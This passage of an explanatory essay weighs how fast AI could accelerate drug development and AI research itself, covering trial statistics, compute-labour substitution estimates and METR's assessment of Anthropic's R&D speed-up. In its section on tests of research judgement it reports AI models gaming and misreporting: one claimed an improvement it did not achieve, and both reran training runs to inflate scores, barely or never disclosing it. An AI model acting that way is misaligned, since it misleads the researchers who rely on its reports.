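Scientists can sometimes shorten or avoid a wait by changing the experiment. Ginkgo incubated some plates for six hours with shaking and others for 20 hours without it, depending on which incubator was free. Cell-free synthesis avoids the wait for cells to grow. Scientists can also study an organism that grows faster. *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (Chalmers, 2026) describes a robot scientist that studies baker's yeast, which can double in about an hour and a half, while many human cells need about a day. This speed helps a lot when the question is about processes that yeast and people share, but experiments on yeast can't show whether a drug will help somebody's memory.

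Simulation can eliminate experiments where scientists understand the rules well. In a 2024 search for new crystals that Dairaghi describes, an AI program learned from simulations that often took days for a single crystal, then screened candidates for about $2.50 of electricity per compound it identified. This spared researchers from making thousands of bad candidates. The team picked six finalists to make and reported one new crystal. But simulation can also waste laboratory time, as the dispute about A-Lab shows. A simulation that ignores disorder will keep predicting "new" compounds that turn into known ones in the furnace.

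A proxy is something quick to measure that stands in for a slower result. For example, doctors can measure blood pressure within weeks instead of waiting years to count strokes. A proxy works well only when the drug affects the real outcome mainly through it. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with more of these were more likely to die. In a large American trial that later counted deaths, 63 of the 755 patients who took one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, so researchers who measured only those would have concluded that the drugs worked.

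Even Ginkgo's plates predicted test-tube results imperfectly. The recipe with the lowest cost in test tubes made the same amount of protein there as another recipe, but in the plates' small wells it made only 0.29 grams per litre, compared with 0.72 for the other. Staff therefore had to retest the best recipes in tubes by hand.

AI could help find better proxies by combining many measurements, such as scans, blood proteins and gene activity. But to check whether a proxy predicts ten-year survival, researchers need data on people followed for ten years. Old records may already include such people, in which case researchers don't have to wait. Old records are less helpful for a new kind of drug, which may do harm in a new way. And without a trusted proxy, researchers must wait ten years to learn whether a vaccine still protects people after that long.

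### How long drug trials take

Clinical trials combine slow biology with the need to protect patients and convince regulators. In *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), the American trade group BIO and its partners give these averages:

| Stage | What it tests | Length | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Safety and dose, usually in dozens of people | 2.3 years | 52% |
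| Phase II | Signs of benefit, often in a few hundred patients | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III | Benefit and harm, often in thousands of patients | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Review | Whether the evidence justifies approval | 1.3 years | 91% |

Multiplying the pass rates gives the 7.9 percent chance of approval mentioned earlier. The lengths add up to 10.5 years, which is longer than some other estimates, partly because the estimates cover different drugs and measure from different starting points. Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, estimates that the trials take about seven years and cost more than a billion dollars per drug.

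A ten-year programme might have two years of laboratory work, seven years of trials and one year of review. If the laboratory work and review became ten times as fast, together they would take 0.3 years instead of three. The trials would still take seven years, so the whole programme would take 7.3 years and be only about 1.4 times as fast.

AI could also speed up parts of the trials. Choosing hospitals, writing documents, finding patients and cleaning data take up some of the seven years. If these jobs took three of those years and also became ten times as fast, the programme would take 4.6 years. This assumes that hospitals and patients respond as quickly as the software that contacts them.

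Reducing the failure rate can matter more than either of these changes. Suppose researchers test one drug candidate at a time for a disease, and move on to the next when it fails. The expected wait for an approved drug is the average time spent on each candidate divided by its chance of success. By BIO's figures, a candidate takes 4.8 years on average, because many fail early, and has a 7.9% chance of success, so the expected wait is 4.8/0.079, or about 61 years.

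| Change | Approvals per 100 candidates | Expected wait, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 61 years |
| Every stage takes half as long | 7.9 | 30 years |
| 85% pass phase I | 12.9 | 49 years |
| Phase II pass rate doubles to 58% | 15.7 | 34 years |
| Half as many failures at every stage | 37 | 19 years |

Doubling the phase II pass rate shortens the wait almost as much as making every stage twice as fast, and it also doubles the number of drugs. Raising the phase I pass rate helps less, because many of the extra candidates fail in phase II after taking more time and money.

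Companies usually test several candidates side by side, so the real wait for a first drug can be much shorter than the one-at-a-time figures. Those figures fit best where each attempt depends on understanding why the last one failed. But even with perfect predictions, a drug that starts trials today would still have to go through them, so a patient who needs it within two years would not benefit from the higher success rate.

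### The record of AI-designed drugs

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) is an early count of trial results. Of 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed phase I, 21 succeeded, or 88 percent. In phase II, 4 of 10 succeeded. The phase I rate is well above the usual 52 percent, which suggests that AI helps chemists design molecules that the body tolerates. The phase II result is weak evidence, because even at the usual success rate of 29 percent, there is about a one in three chance that at least 4 of 10 drugs would succeed.

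The most promising phase II result of 2025 came from rentosertib, a drug for a lung-scarring disease. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, those on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each group had only about 18 patients, so a larger trial could easily find a smaller benefit or none. Insilico settled on the molecule in early 2021 after about 18 months of work, which was unusually fast, but the trial results did not appear in a journal until more than four years later.

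Recursion, another AI drug company, was less successful. Its software analysed pictures of cells and picked out an existing compound as a possible treatment for a disease of blood vessels in the brain. Early trial results suggested a benefit, but longer follow-up didn't confirm it, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025.

In December 2025 the Japanese company Takeda announced that zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, had succeeded in phase III. Nimbus Therapeutics and the software company Schrödinger had designed it with physics simulations and some machine learning, and no drug designed this way had got further by then. An approved psoriasis drug already targeted the same protein, so the designers knew that blocking it worked and needed a better molecule to do so. Many phase II failures come from choosing the wrong protein, and zasocitinib gives little evidence that AI can prevent them.

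### Teslo on rules and intelligence

Teslo argues that factors other than intelligence often limit medicine. Since about 1960, the number of new drugs per dollar of research has mostly fallen, even though scientific tools have become vastly better. Teslo also cites "baby KJ", an infant whom doctors saved with a gene-editing treatment made for that one child. The scientists know how to make similar treatments for other children, but manufacturing costs, partly due to regulatory requirements, make this hard. Better AI research would not by itself remove those requirements.

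An employee of an AI company told Teslo that AI would soon be so persuasive that politics would not be an obstacle. Teslo compares medicine with housing, which has become more expensive even though builders have had better technology for decades. The comparison is a good reply to the idea that solutions get adopted because they exist, but a weaker reply to someone who expects AI to change the evidence regulators require.

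The decline in drugs per dollar doesn't clearly support Teslo either. It could mean that rules cancelled out the benefits of better science, or that science got better at making molecules without getting better at predicting which would help patients. Teslo notes that the decline has eased in the last decade, apparently partly because genetics has improved predictions and partly because companies have moved towards cancers and rare diseases, where regulators often ask for less evidence.

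Better predictions could also make trials smaller. Let d be a drug's average benefit divided by the standard deviation of the outcome among patients. A common rule of thumb for a trial with two equal groups is that it needs about

32/d²

patients in total to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the benefit. A drug with a d of 0.2 needs about 800 patients. Suppose, though, that it greatly helps a quarter of them, with a d of 0.8, and does nothing for the rest. If AI could identify that quarter in advance, a trial would need only 50 patients. Researchers would have to screen about 200 people to find them, which is still much easier than treating 800.

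Such a trial would finish recruiting sooner, but each patient would need as much follow-up as before. Researchers would also learn little from it about rare harms. By the formula used earlier for driverless cars, they need about 3,000 patients without a single case to be fairly sure that a side effect occurs in fewer than one in 1,000. Regulators may accept that uncertainty for a drug that treats a fatal cancer and collect safety data after approval, but they have much less reason to accept it for a pill that healthy people take for decades.

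If AI predicted trial results reliably enough, regulators might let a prediction replace part of a trial, but they would want the model tested first. Showing with 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of its predictions of success are right would take 59 correct ones in a row. Testing it on old trials would be quick, but their results may have been in the model's training data. New phase II trials could all run at the same time, but they would still take three or four years on average, and a single wrong prediction would mean testing more drugs. At least one round of slow trials would therefore be needed before the rules changed, unless politicians decided to take the risk earlier.

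Teslo adds that better medical models need human data from trials, and that nothing else can fully replace it. Slow trials then limit both the supply of drugs and AI's ability to predict which drugs work. Faster trials would help with both, but smaller or fewer trials would produce less data for training the next model.

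## Evidence from inside AI companies

AI research also needs experiments, but they run on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow. It is less clear how far a company could get with more research labour and no more chips. The most direct work on this is Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the inconclusive attempt mentioned earlier to estimate σ for AI research. They collected figures on staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

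### What four companies bought

Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that decade. A company that can easily replace researchers with computing should have responded by buying far more computing per researcher, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should have kept the ratio about the same. Here, σ is the percentage by which computing per researcher rises when wages rise one percent relative to the price of computing.

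Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, which means that labour and computing replace each other easily. When they added the size of each company's training runs to the calculation, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

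The estimates differ so much because the second calculation counts frontier-scale experiments instead of raw computing. A frontier-scale experiment is a trial that uses about as much computing as the company's largest training runs. The number a company can run is

E = x · (research computing / training computing)

where x depends on how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller trials. A company that spends a third as much computing on research as on training can run only a third of one frontier-scale experiment. If trials a thousandth of the size reliably show what will happen at full scale, x is 1,000 and the company can run the equivalent of 333.

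The same company history can support both answers. Suppose wages rise tenfold relative to the price of computing, and a company hires ten times as many people while its training runs and research computing both grow 10,000-fold.

| | Counting computing | Counting frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative to wages | A tenth of what it was | 1,000 times what it was |
| Amount per researcher | 1,000 times as much | A tenth as much |
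| Implied σ | 3 | 1/3 |

The company bought far more computing as computing became cheaper. But if its purchases are measured in experiments, each one became a thousand times more expensive. The company kept paying for them, which suggests it couldn't manage without them.

So it matters a great deal whether small experiments are informative. They may not be if much of the measured gain in efficiency comes from a handful of changes that help more as training runs get bigger, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests. Davidson's best argument against the ceiling is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. This argument fails if researchers need frontier-scale experiments, because a better algorithm makes the trial and the final training run more effective by the same factor, so the company can still run only as many frontier-scale trials as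 before.

But Whitfill and Wu hold x fixed, and AI might raise it. An AI researcher that could predict large runs from small ones better than people can would in effect allow more frontier-scale experiments on the same chips.

The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption holds the number of frontier-scale experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the resulting estimate of σ badly wrong. Their staff counts include people in sales and operations, and they have only 27 observations. When they calculated the price of computing another way, the baseline estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They call that result qualitatively similar, but it is just below 1, the point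 at which the scarcer input starts to limit output.

One reason to distrust the baseline in particular is that adding the size of training runs changed the estimate completely, when it shouldn't have changed much if raw computing were the right thing to count. If σ is below 1, Whitfill and Wu consider a software intelligence explosion implausible. An explosion would then require ideas to become so much easier to find as algorithms improved that human researchers could have set one off by themselves.

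### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Those figures stop in 2024, before AI did much AI research. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, has since studied one company, Anthropic. METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, at a level equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

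METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent gains, or its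 models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that including recent unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's expectations are therefore unlikely to have biased the estimate upward.

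METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed when it began in late 2025. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

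*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. An Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), says this finding covers limits on both computing power and data. METR's finding is the most direct published evidence that neither shortage was about to halt progress at a leading company.

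It is weaker evidence that the shortages weren't slowing progress, or that they wouldn't matter to a poorer company. Anthropic spent about $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A company that quadruples its computing budget every year may not see bottlenecks because it keeps paying to remove them.

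### What Anthropic removed

Outsiders can't examine METR's reasons for the finding about bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is believable, since a rival would learn a lot from knowing what does and doesn't limit Anthropic's research. But the redactions leave the public with METR's judgement and a set of benchmark scores.

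METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Halfway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing between making models more capable and making them safer.

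Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its private ones where outsiders can compare them. In August the company said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

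The number 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic therefore had some reason to prefer a figure below 2 and no obvious reason to exaggerate the acceleration in its Risk Report.

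### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks a doubling implies something much larger about the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets there in three steps:

1. A model's abilities depend on both its algorithms and its training compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, so algorithms must account for all of the acceleration. If each used to provide half of the progress, algorithms now have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra's own figure is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because the inputs are uncertain.
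2. Better algorithms come from research labour and experiment compute. Cotra gives them equal weight and uses the formula with σ = 1, so the pace is the square root of labour times experiment compute. If experiment compute has stayed on its old path, doubling the pace takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the company needs ever more labour just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra thinks the figure may be about ten.

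Cotra uses a tenfold rise in labour to mean that everybody at the company gets ten days' work done in one. This differs from having ten times as many employees, who would duplicate each other's work and spend much of their time in meetings. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain of this kind as one where the company would be equally happy to keep its AI help or to have no AI help and a staff who did everything four times as fast.

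Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, surprisingly close to her own figure of ten. People are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up, so the match is weaker support than it looks. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey for this reason, and for its sample size and question framing. Counting code is no more reliable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but says that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

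A randomised test would be more convincing, and METR has run a small one. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast.

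This compares two AI models, so the gain over working without AI could be much larger. But making a script faster is an unusual research task, because the goal is a single number and participants can find out within minutes whether a change has helped.

### Whether experiment compute grew too

Cotra's second step assumes that Anthropic's experiment compute grew no faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this is unlikely because a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong incentive to give them more compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that is a separate budget from experiment compute.

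Tadepalli uses almost the same formula as Cotra, with labour raised to the power 0.55 and experiment compute to the power 0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour provides 55 percent of the speed-up and experiment compute provides 45 percent. Splitting the 80 percent that METR attributes to AI in this way gives 44 percent to AI and 36 percent to experiment compute. The remaining 20 percent still comes from whatever other factors METR meant.

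The two assumptions lead to very different estimates of how much AI is helping researchers. This table uses Cotra's equal weights, assumes that algorithms used to provide half of all progress, and leaves out her third step.

| Overall pace | Pace of algorithmic progress | Labour needed if experiment compute stays on its old path | Labour needed if it grows in step with labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 1.6 times |
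| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times | 3 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times | 5 times |

If progress has doubled, AI has made Anthropic's researchers either nine times or three times as productive, depending on the company's budget for experiment compute, which outsiders can't see. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the speedup in progress adds even more uncertainty. If experiment compute stayed on its old path, that range is consistent with a gain in labour of anywhere from 2.6-fold to 25-fold. Cotra's "about ten" is therefore considerably less certain than the doubling it is based on, as she would probably accept.

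Both assumptions could be wrong. Total spending on computing has roughly quadrupled each year since 2023, but steady growth at that rate would already be reflected in the earlier pace of progress. For Tadepalli to be right, computing for research must have started growing faster than before, perhaps because Anthropic moved chips from other work. Extra computing may also get more expensive the more a company wants. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article written by an AI model, Tadepalli answers that AI's share would reach 80 percent only if the cost of additional computing rose about 2.5 times with every doubling, which would be extremely steep.

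The same article quotes employees from METR's interviews. One said they were now held back only by ideas and computing power, not by writing code. Another said that people could "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked. These are single remarks, but they fit Tadepalli's account better than Cotra's. Researchers who test ten ideas where they used to test one need more computing power, and Anthropic has a strong reason to give them the chips.

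METR's 80 percent and Tadepalli's 44 percent may both be right, because they describe different counterfactuals. Without AI, Anthropic would have had less reason to buy the extra experiment compute, so one can fairly count that compute as an effect of AI. But if Anthropic had been unable to get it, for example because of a chip shortage or a legal limit, the table's formula implies that more than half of the acceleration would have been lost. With three times the labour and no extra experiment compute, algorithms would have improved about 1.7 times as fast, and overall progress would have been about 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast.

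All of this assumes that σ is 1. If σ is closer to Whitfill and Wu's estimate for frontier-scale experiments, no amount of labour alone could have tripled the pace of algorithmic progress. In that case, either experiment compute also grew a lot or the benchmark scores overstate the progress.

### Tests of research judgement

Amdahl's law also applies to researchers, so the share of AI research that AI can't yet speed up limits how much more productive it can make them. AI can make them ten times as productive only if it speeds up more than 90 percent of their work, while about two-thirds could be enough for a threefold gain.

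Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Tests by outsiders have produced less favorable results, at least when the AI had to choose the idea as well as carry it out.

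In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe one such test by Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time (3,000 hours on a specialised chip) to invent a way of improving a model after pre-training. The target was a recent method called SDPO, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither AI had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

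On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement, apparently by copying older methods. Its method also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 percent after Epoch AI adjusted for that. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although its write-up claimed one.

Both models also wasted experiments by repeating nearly identical training runs when they got stuck, until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol did not mention its reruns at all. A researcher would have had to check everything the models reported, which would offset some of the time AI saves. More experiment compute would not have helped much here, since the models were already using the compute they had to inflate their scores.

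Newer models probably had SDPO in their training data but still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, using a partial version of SDPO without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO, got several bad results and dropped it. So it was hard both to come up with the idea and to keep working on it after discouraging results.

The comparison is a bit unfair to the AI, because SDPO is a success that somebody chose to publish. Most human teams with the same starting point and a few thousand dollars of computing would presumably not have come up with anything as good. The comparison also covers only one task, and Owen and Bye say recent models do far better on it than models would have a year earlier.

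In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central questions of two papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have memorised the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results, since they knew the subject better than an ordinary reviewer would.

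The agents did all of the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the authors rejected both pieces of work. Someone who has spent months on a question may judge an answer too harshly if it differs from their own, and two papers is a very small sample. Still, the result matches LabBench, where AI agents were much better at understanding old biology experiments than at choosing new ones.

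AI could still be speeding up work at Anthropic despite these failures, because people there can choose the questions and leave the engineering to AI. But the failures make a tenfold gain in labour harder to believe, since people would have to choose ideas, interpret results and check the AI's reports in less than a tenth of the time the research used to take. A threefold gain is much easier to reconcile with the tests.

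Researchers can get round this by using computing in place of judgement. If AI can write the code for ten ideas by the afternoon, a researcher who can't tell which is best can test them all. That makes good judgement less important for cheap experiments, but somebody still has to choose which frontier-scale experiments to run, because a company can afford only a few.

### Work that is harder to grade

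METR's finding is about well-specified tasks, which a computer or another AI model can grade. METR warns that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" work, where it is hard even to define a good result. Developers can train models directly on gradable tasks, using the methods described earlier, so AI should improve fastest at these tasks and may not be improving as quickly at others. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning its best models already pass most of the questions, so the scores are a weaker measure of how much better each new model is.

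Some apparent improvements in algorithms may be improvements in data, and Epoch AI suggests that better data might account for most software progress. If so, some of the "algorithmic" acceleration in Cotra's calculation could come from AI helping Anthropic to write tasks, build graders and filter text. That would be good evidence that AI can relieve a data shortage in programming and mathematics, but little evidence that it can do so in contract law, where a lawyer still has to write the list of points, or in jobs that nobody has recorded.

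Epoch AI has tried to measure the difference by giving models its own employees' work, including planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average against the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models and found that none met the standard on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the key findings.

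Hong's results also show that a capability index is a poor guide to performance on such work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have roughly the same score on Epoch AI's index, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on the employees' tasks. A company's rising index score could therefore overstate or understate how fast its models are improving at this kind of work. Fable 5.2's score on the employees' tasks works out to about 82 percent, compared with 65 percent for Fable 5.1 a month earlier. If Epoch AI graded both models in the same way, models are also improving quickly at at least some messy work.

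## How forecasters weigh these limits

Epoch AI could measure progress on its own messy work because its staff wrote down the tasks and graded the results. For most jobs, nobody has done either. Tom Davidson thinks AI could learn most of those jobs within about a year of when it transforms AI research, while Tom Reed thinks it would take several years longer.

### Two chains of premises

Davidson's argument for Forethought goes roughly like this:

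1. AI companies automate AI research. They can study every mistake the AI makes, because the work happens inside the company.
2. The automated researchers find a learning method that needs about as few examples as a person does.
3. That method also works for jobs outside AI research, because learning methods carry over between subjects much better than trained models do.
4. AI then needs only a modest amount of data about each job, and companies can buy it within months.

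Reed starts from the idea that nobody gets good at most things without practice. In an interview with Transformer, he applied it to AI research as well:

1. Research draws on many skills that take experience, from choosing promising ideas to running enormous computing clusters.
2. Much of that experience exists only in people's heads, or depends on studies that nobody has carried out.
3. A more efficient learner doesn't help if the amount of relevant data is zero.
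4. Companies therefore have to collect the data. Each attempt takes months, the first one probably fails, and the delays add up to several years.

Davidson and Reed agree about more than these lists suggest. Davidson accepts that data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research, since there is plenty of code to learn from but little data that shows good research judgement. For most of the essay, Reed supposes that companies do automate AI research, and argues that the resulting AI still couldn't cure Alzheimer's or run a large company. Both sides expect slow experiments to delay AI's effects on the world even after somebody builds a fully general AI.

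The forecasters disagree about whether AI researchers can find a generally useful learning method while practising mostly on computer tasks. Davidson suggests developing the method on some digital tasks, such as programming and mathematics, and then testing it on very different ones, such as an online fantasy game, specialised accounting software and badly designed government computer systems. The researchers would also test it on a few real jobs, and keep whatever carried over.

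He points out that evolution did something harder. It shaped the human brain only for life on the savannah, yet the same brain can do string theory. Reed draws the opposite lesson, that evolution succeeded because it had a wide range of real problems to work with. Reed seems right about the history, because people on the savannah also had to raise children, make tools and negotiate with their relatives. But AI researchers can aim for generality and measure their progress, so they may need less variety than evolution did.

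### Better scores or better AI

Reed named his essay *The Goodhart Singularity* after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. He argues that an AI improving itself in isolation would keep getting better at its tests without becoming much more useful outside them. As evidence, he cites a finding that the people who maintain the software would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on a popular programming benchmark.

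Suppose a model passes 60 percent of such tasks but the maintainers would accept only half of those solutions, so its real success rate is 30 percent. Its successor passes 80 percent. The real rate may have risen to 40 percent, or the new model may just be better at passing the tests, and an automated researcher that sees only the test scores can't tell which.

Reed also borrows an argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Some data exist only once people make choices, so no simulator can supply them in advance. A restaurant owner finds out whether a dish is good value by putting it on the menu. The argument is strong for running a business or winning an election, but much weaker for tax accounting or chemistry, where the right answer doesn't depend on what customers turn out to want.

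Patel answers a similar objection in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) by listing measures that are harder to game. Researchers can check how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. They could also train a model only on writing from before 1700 and see whether it can work out general relativity. Past learning methods have also spread well beyond their original tasks. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, began as a way to improve translation.

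These would be good tests of a learning method, but a video game gives quick, clear feedback. A lawyer learns from a client's vague complaint, or from a clause that fails six years after she wrote it. A method could pass all of Patel's tests and still learn poorly from feedback like that, so Reed's objection is strongest for jobs where results are slow or hard to interpret.

### What the training experiments say

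Davidson's second step would need little defence if sample efficiency were improving quickly. The small-scale experiments described earlier found gains of about five- to thirteenfold, mostly from using much more computing power on the same text, but the gap in sample efficiency between models and people is 50,000-fold or more.

Newer evidence suggests that learning methods have improved fairly slowly. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a typical public model design and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computing needed for a given score 12-fold, while better model designs and training methods cut it only 3.7-fold. By the square-root rule used earlier, a 3.7-fold saving in computing means needing about half as much data.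 If the data needed halved every six years, closing a 50,000-fold gap would take about a century.

That is probably too pessimistic. Their training runs were tiny, and some methods help only in large ones. The experiment used only public designs, so it leaves out whatever leading companies have kept secret. But it supports Reed's complaint that AI companies don't have a strong record of improving sample efficiency.

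Patel draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same experiment. The public datasets improved mostly through better filtering and synthetic text, and machine-learning researchers can do both without being experts in law or medicine. If AI can automate those researchers, it can also automate that work. This is a good reply to the argument that AI research will stall for lack of good text, but it doesn't bring AI closer to doing jobs nobody has written about, because filtering can only select from text that already exists.

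Recent figures from OpenAI also suggest that a general stall is unlikely. The company published how well 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predict a fixed sample of its own code after pre-training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026) calculate that the loss, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Evidently, any shortage of text has not stopped pre-training from improving at OpenAI. But code is the field with the most data, and the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from computing, data or better methods.

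Davidson says he is unsure that anyone will close the gap by training models from scratch, and he doesn't rely on it. He puts more hope in models that learn from material in their prompts, as current models do when given a few worked examples. This already takes far less data than training does. An AI that had read trillions of tokens could pick up a new job from a few months of material, much as an educated adult does. If that works, the 50,000-fold gap matters much less, because companies would need the huge dataset only once, though they would still need some examples of each job.

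### How long it takes to record a job

Davidson thinks collecting those examples could be quick. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. Doing this for all 923 occupations in the US government's catalogue would take nearly a million people. Paying each $10,000 would cost about $9 billion, slightly less than Anthropic spends on computing in three months.

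But 300 years of experience collected in four months includes no project followed for longer than four months. The cameras would record some lawyers drafting contracts and others arguing over old ones, and AI could learn a good deal by combining the two. But the cameras wouldn't record any lawyer finding out how her own draft turned out. Greater sample efficiency reduces the number of examples a learner needs, and running many copies of an AI lets it collect more of them at once, but neither makes slow results arrive sooner. For work with quick results, such as bookkeeping or customer service, Davidson's few months seem plausible. For work with slow results, such as managing a forest or designing a bridge, AI would depend on whatever old records people had kept.

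Companies may also refuse to hand over their records. Many get most of their value from knowing how to do something their competitors can't, and AI suppliers currently win customers by promising never to train on their data. Davidson replies that an AI company could pay more than the secrets are worth to their owner, or train a separate model for that customer's exclusive use. He admits that executives might still refuse and that staff might resist training their replacements. He guesses that AI could take over most of the work in highly competitive industries less than a year after a software intelligence explosion, because once one firm agrees, its competitors would have to follow. His guess doesn't cover hospitals, schools and government offices, which face much less competition.

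### Three years of progress in one

The best-known attempt to quantify such an explosion is Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They imagine a company with AI that can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company gets no more computing power. They estimate a 60 percent chance that AI then makes more than three years of progress, at the recent pace, within one year, and a 20 percent chance that it makes more than ten.

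In their model, software keeps doubling in quality, and each doubling takes a different time from the last:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

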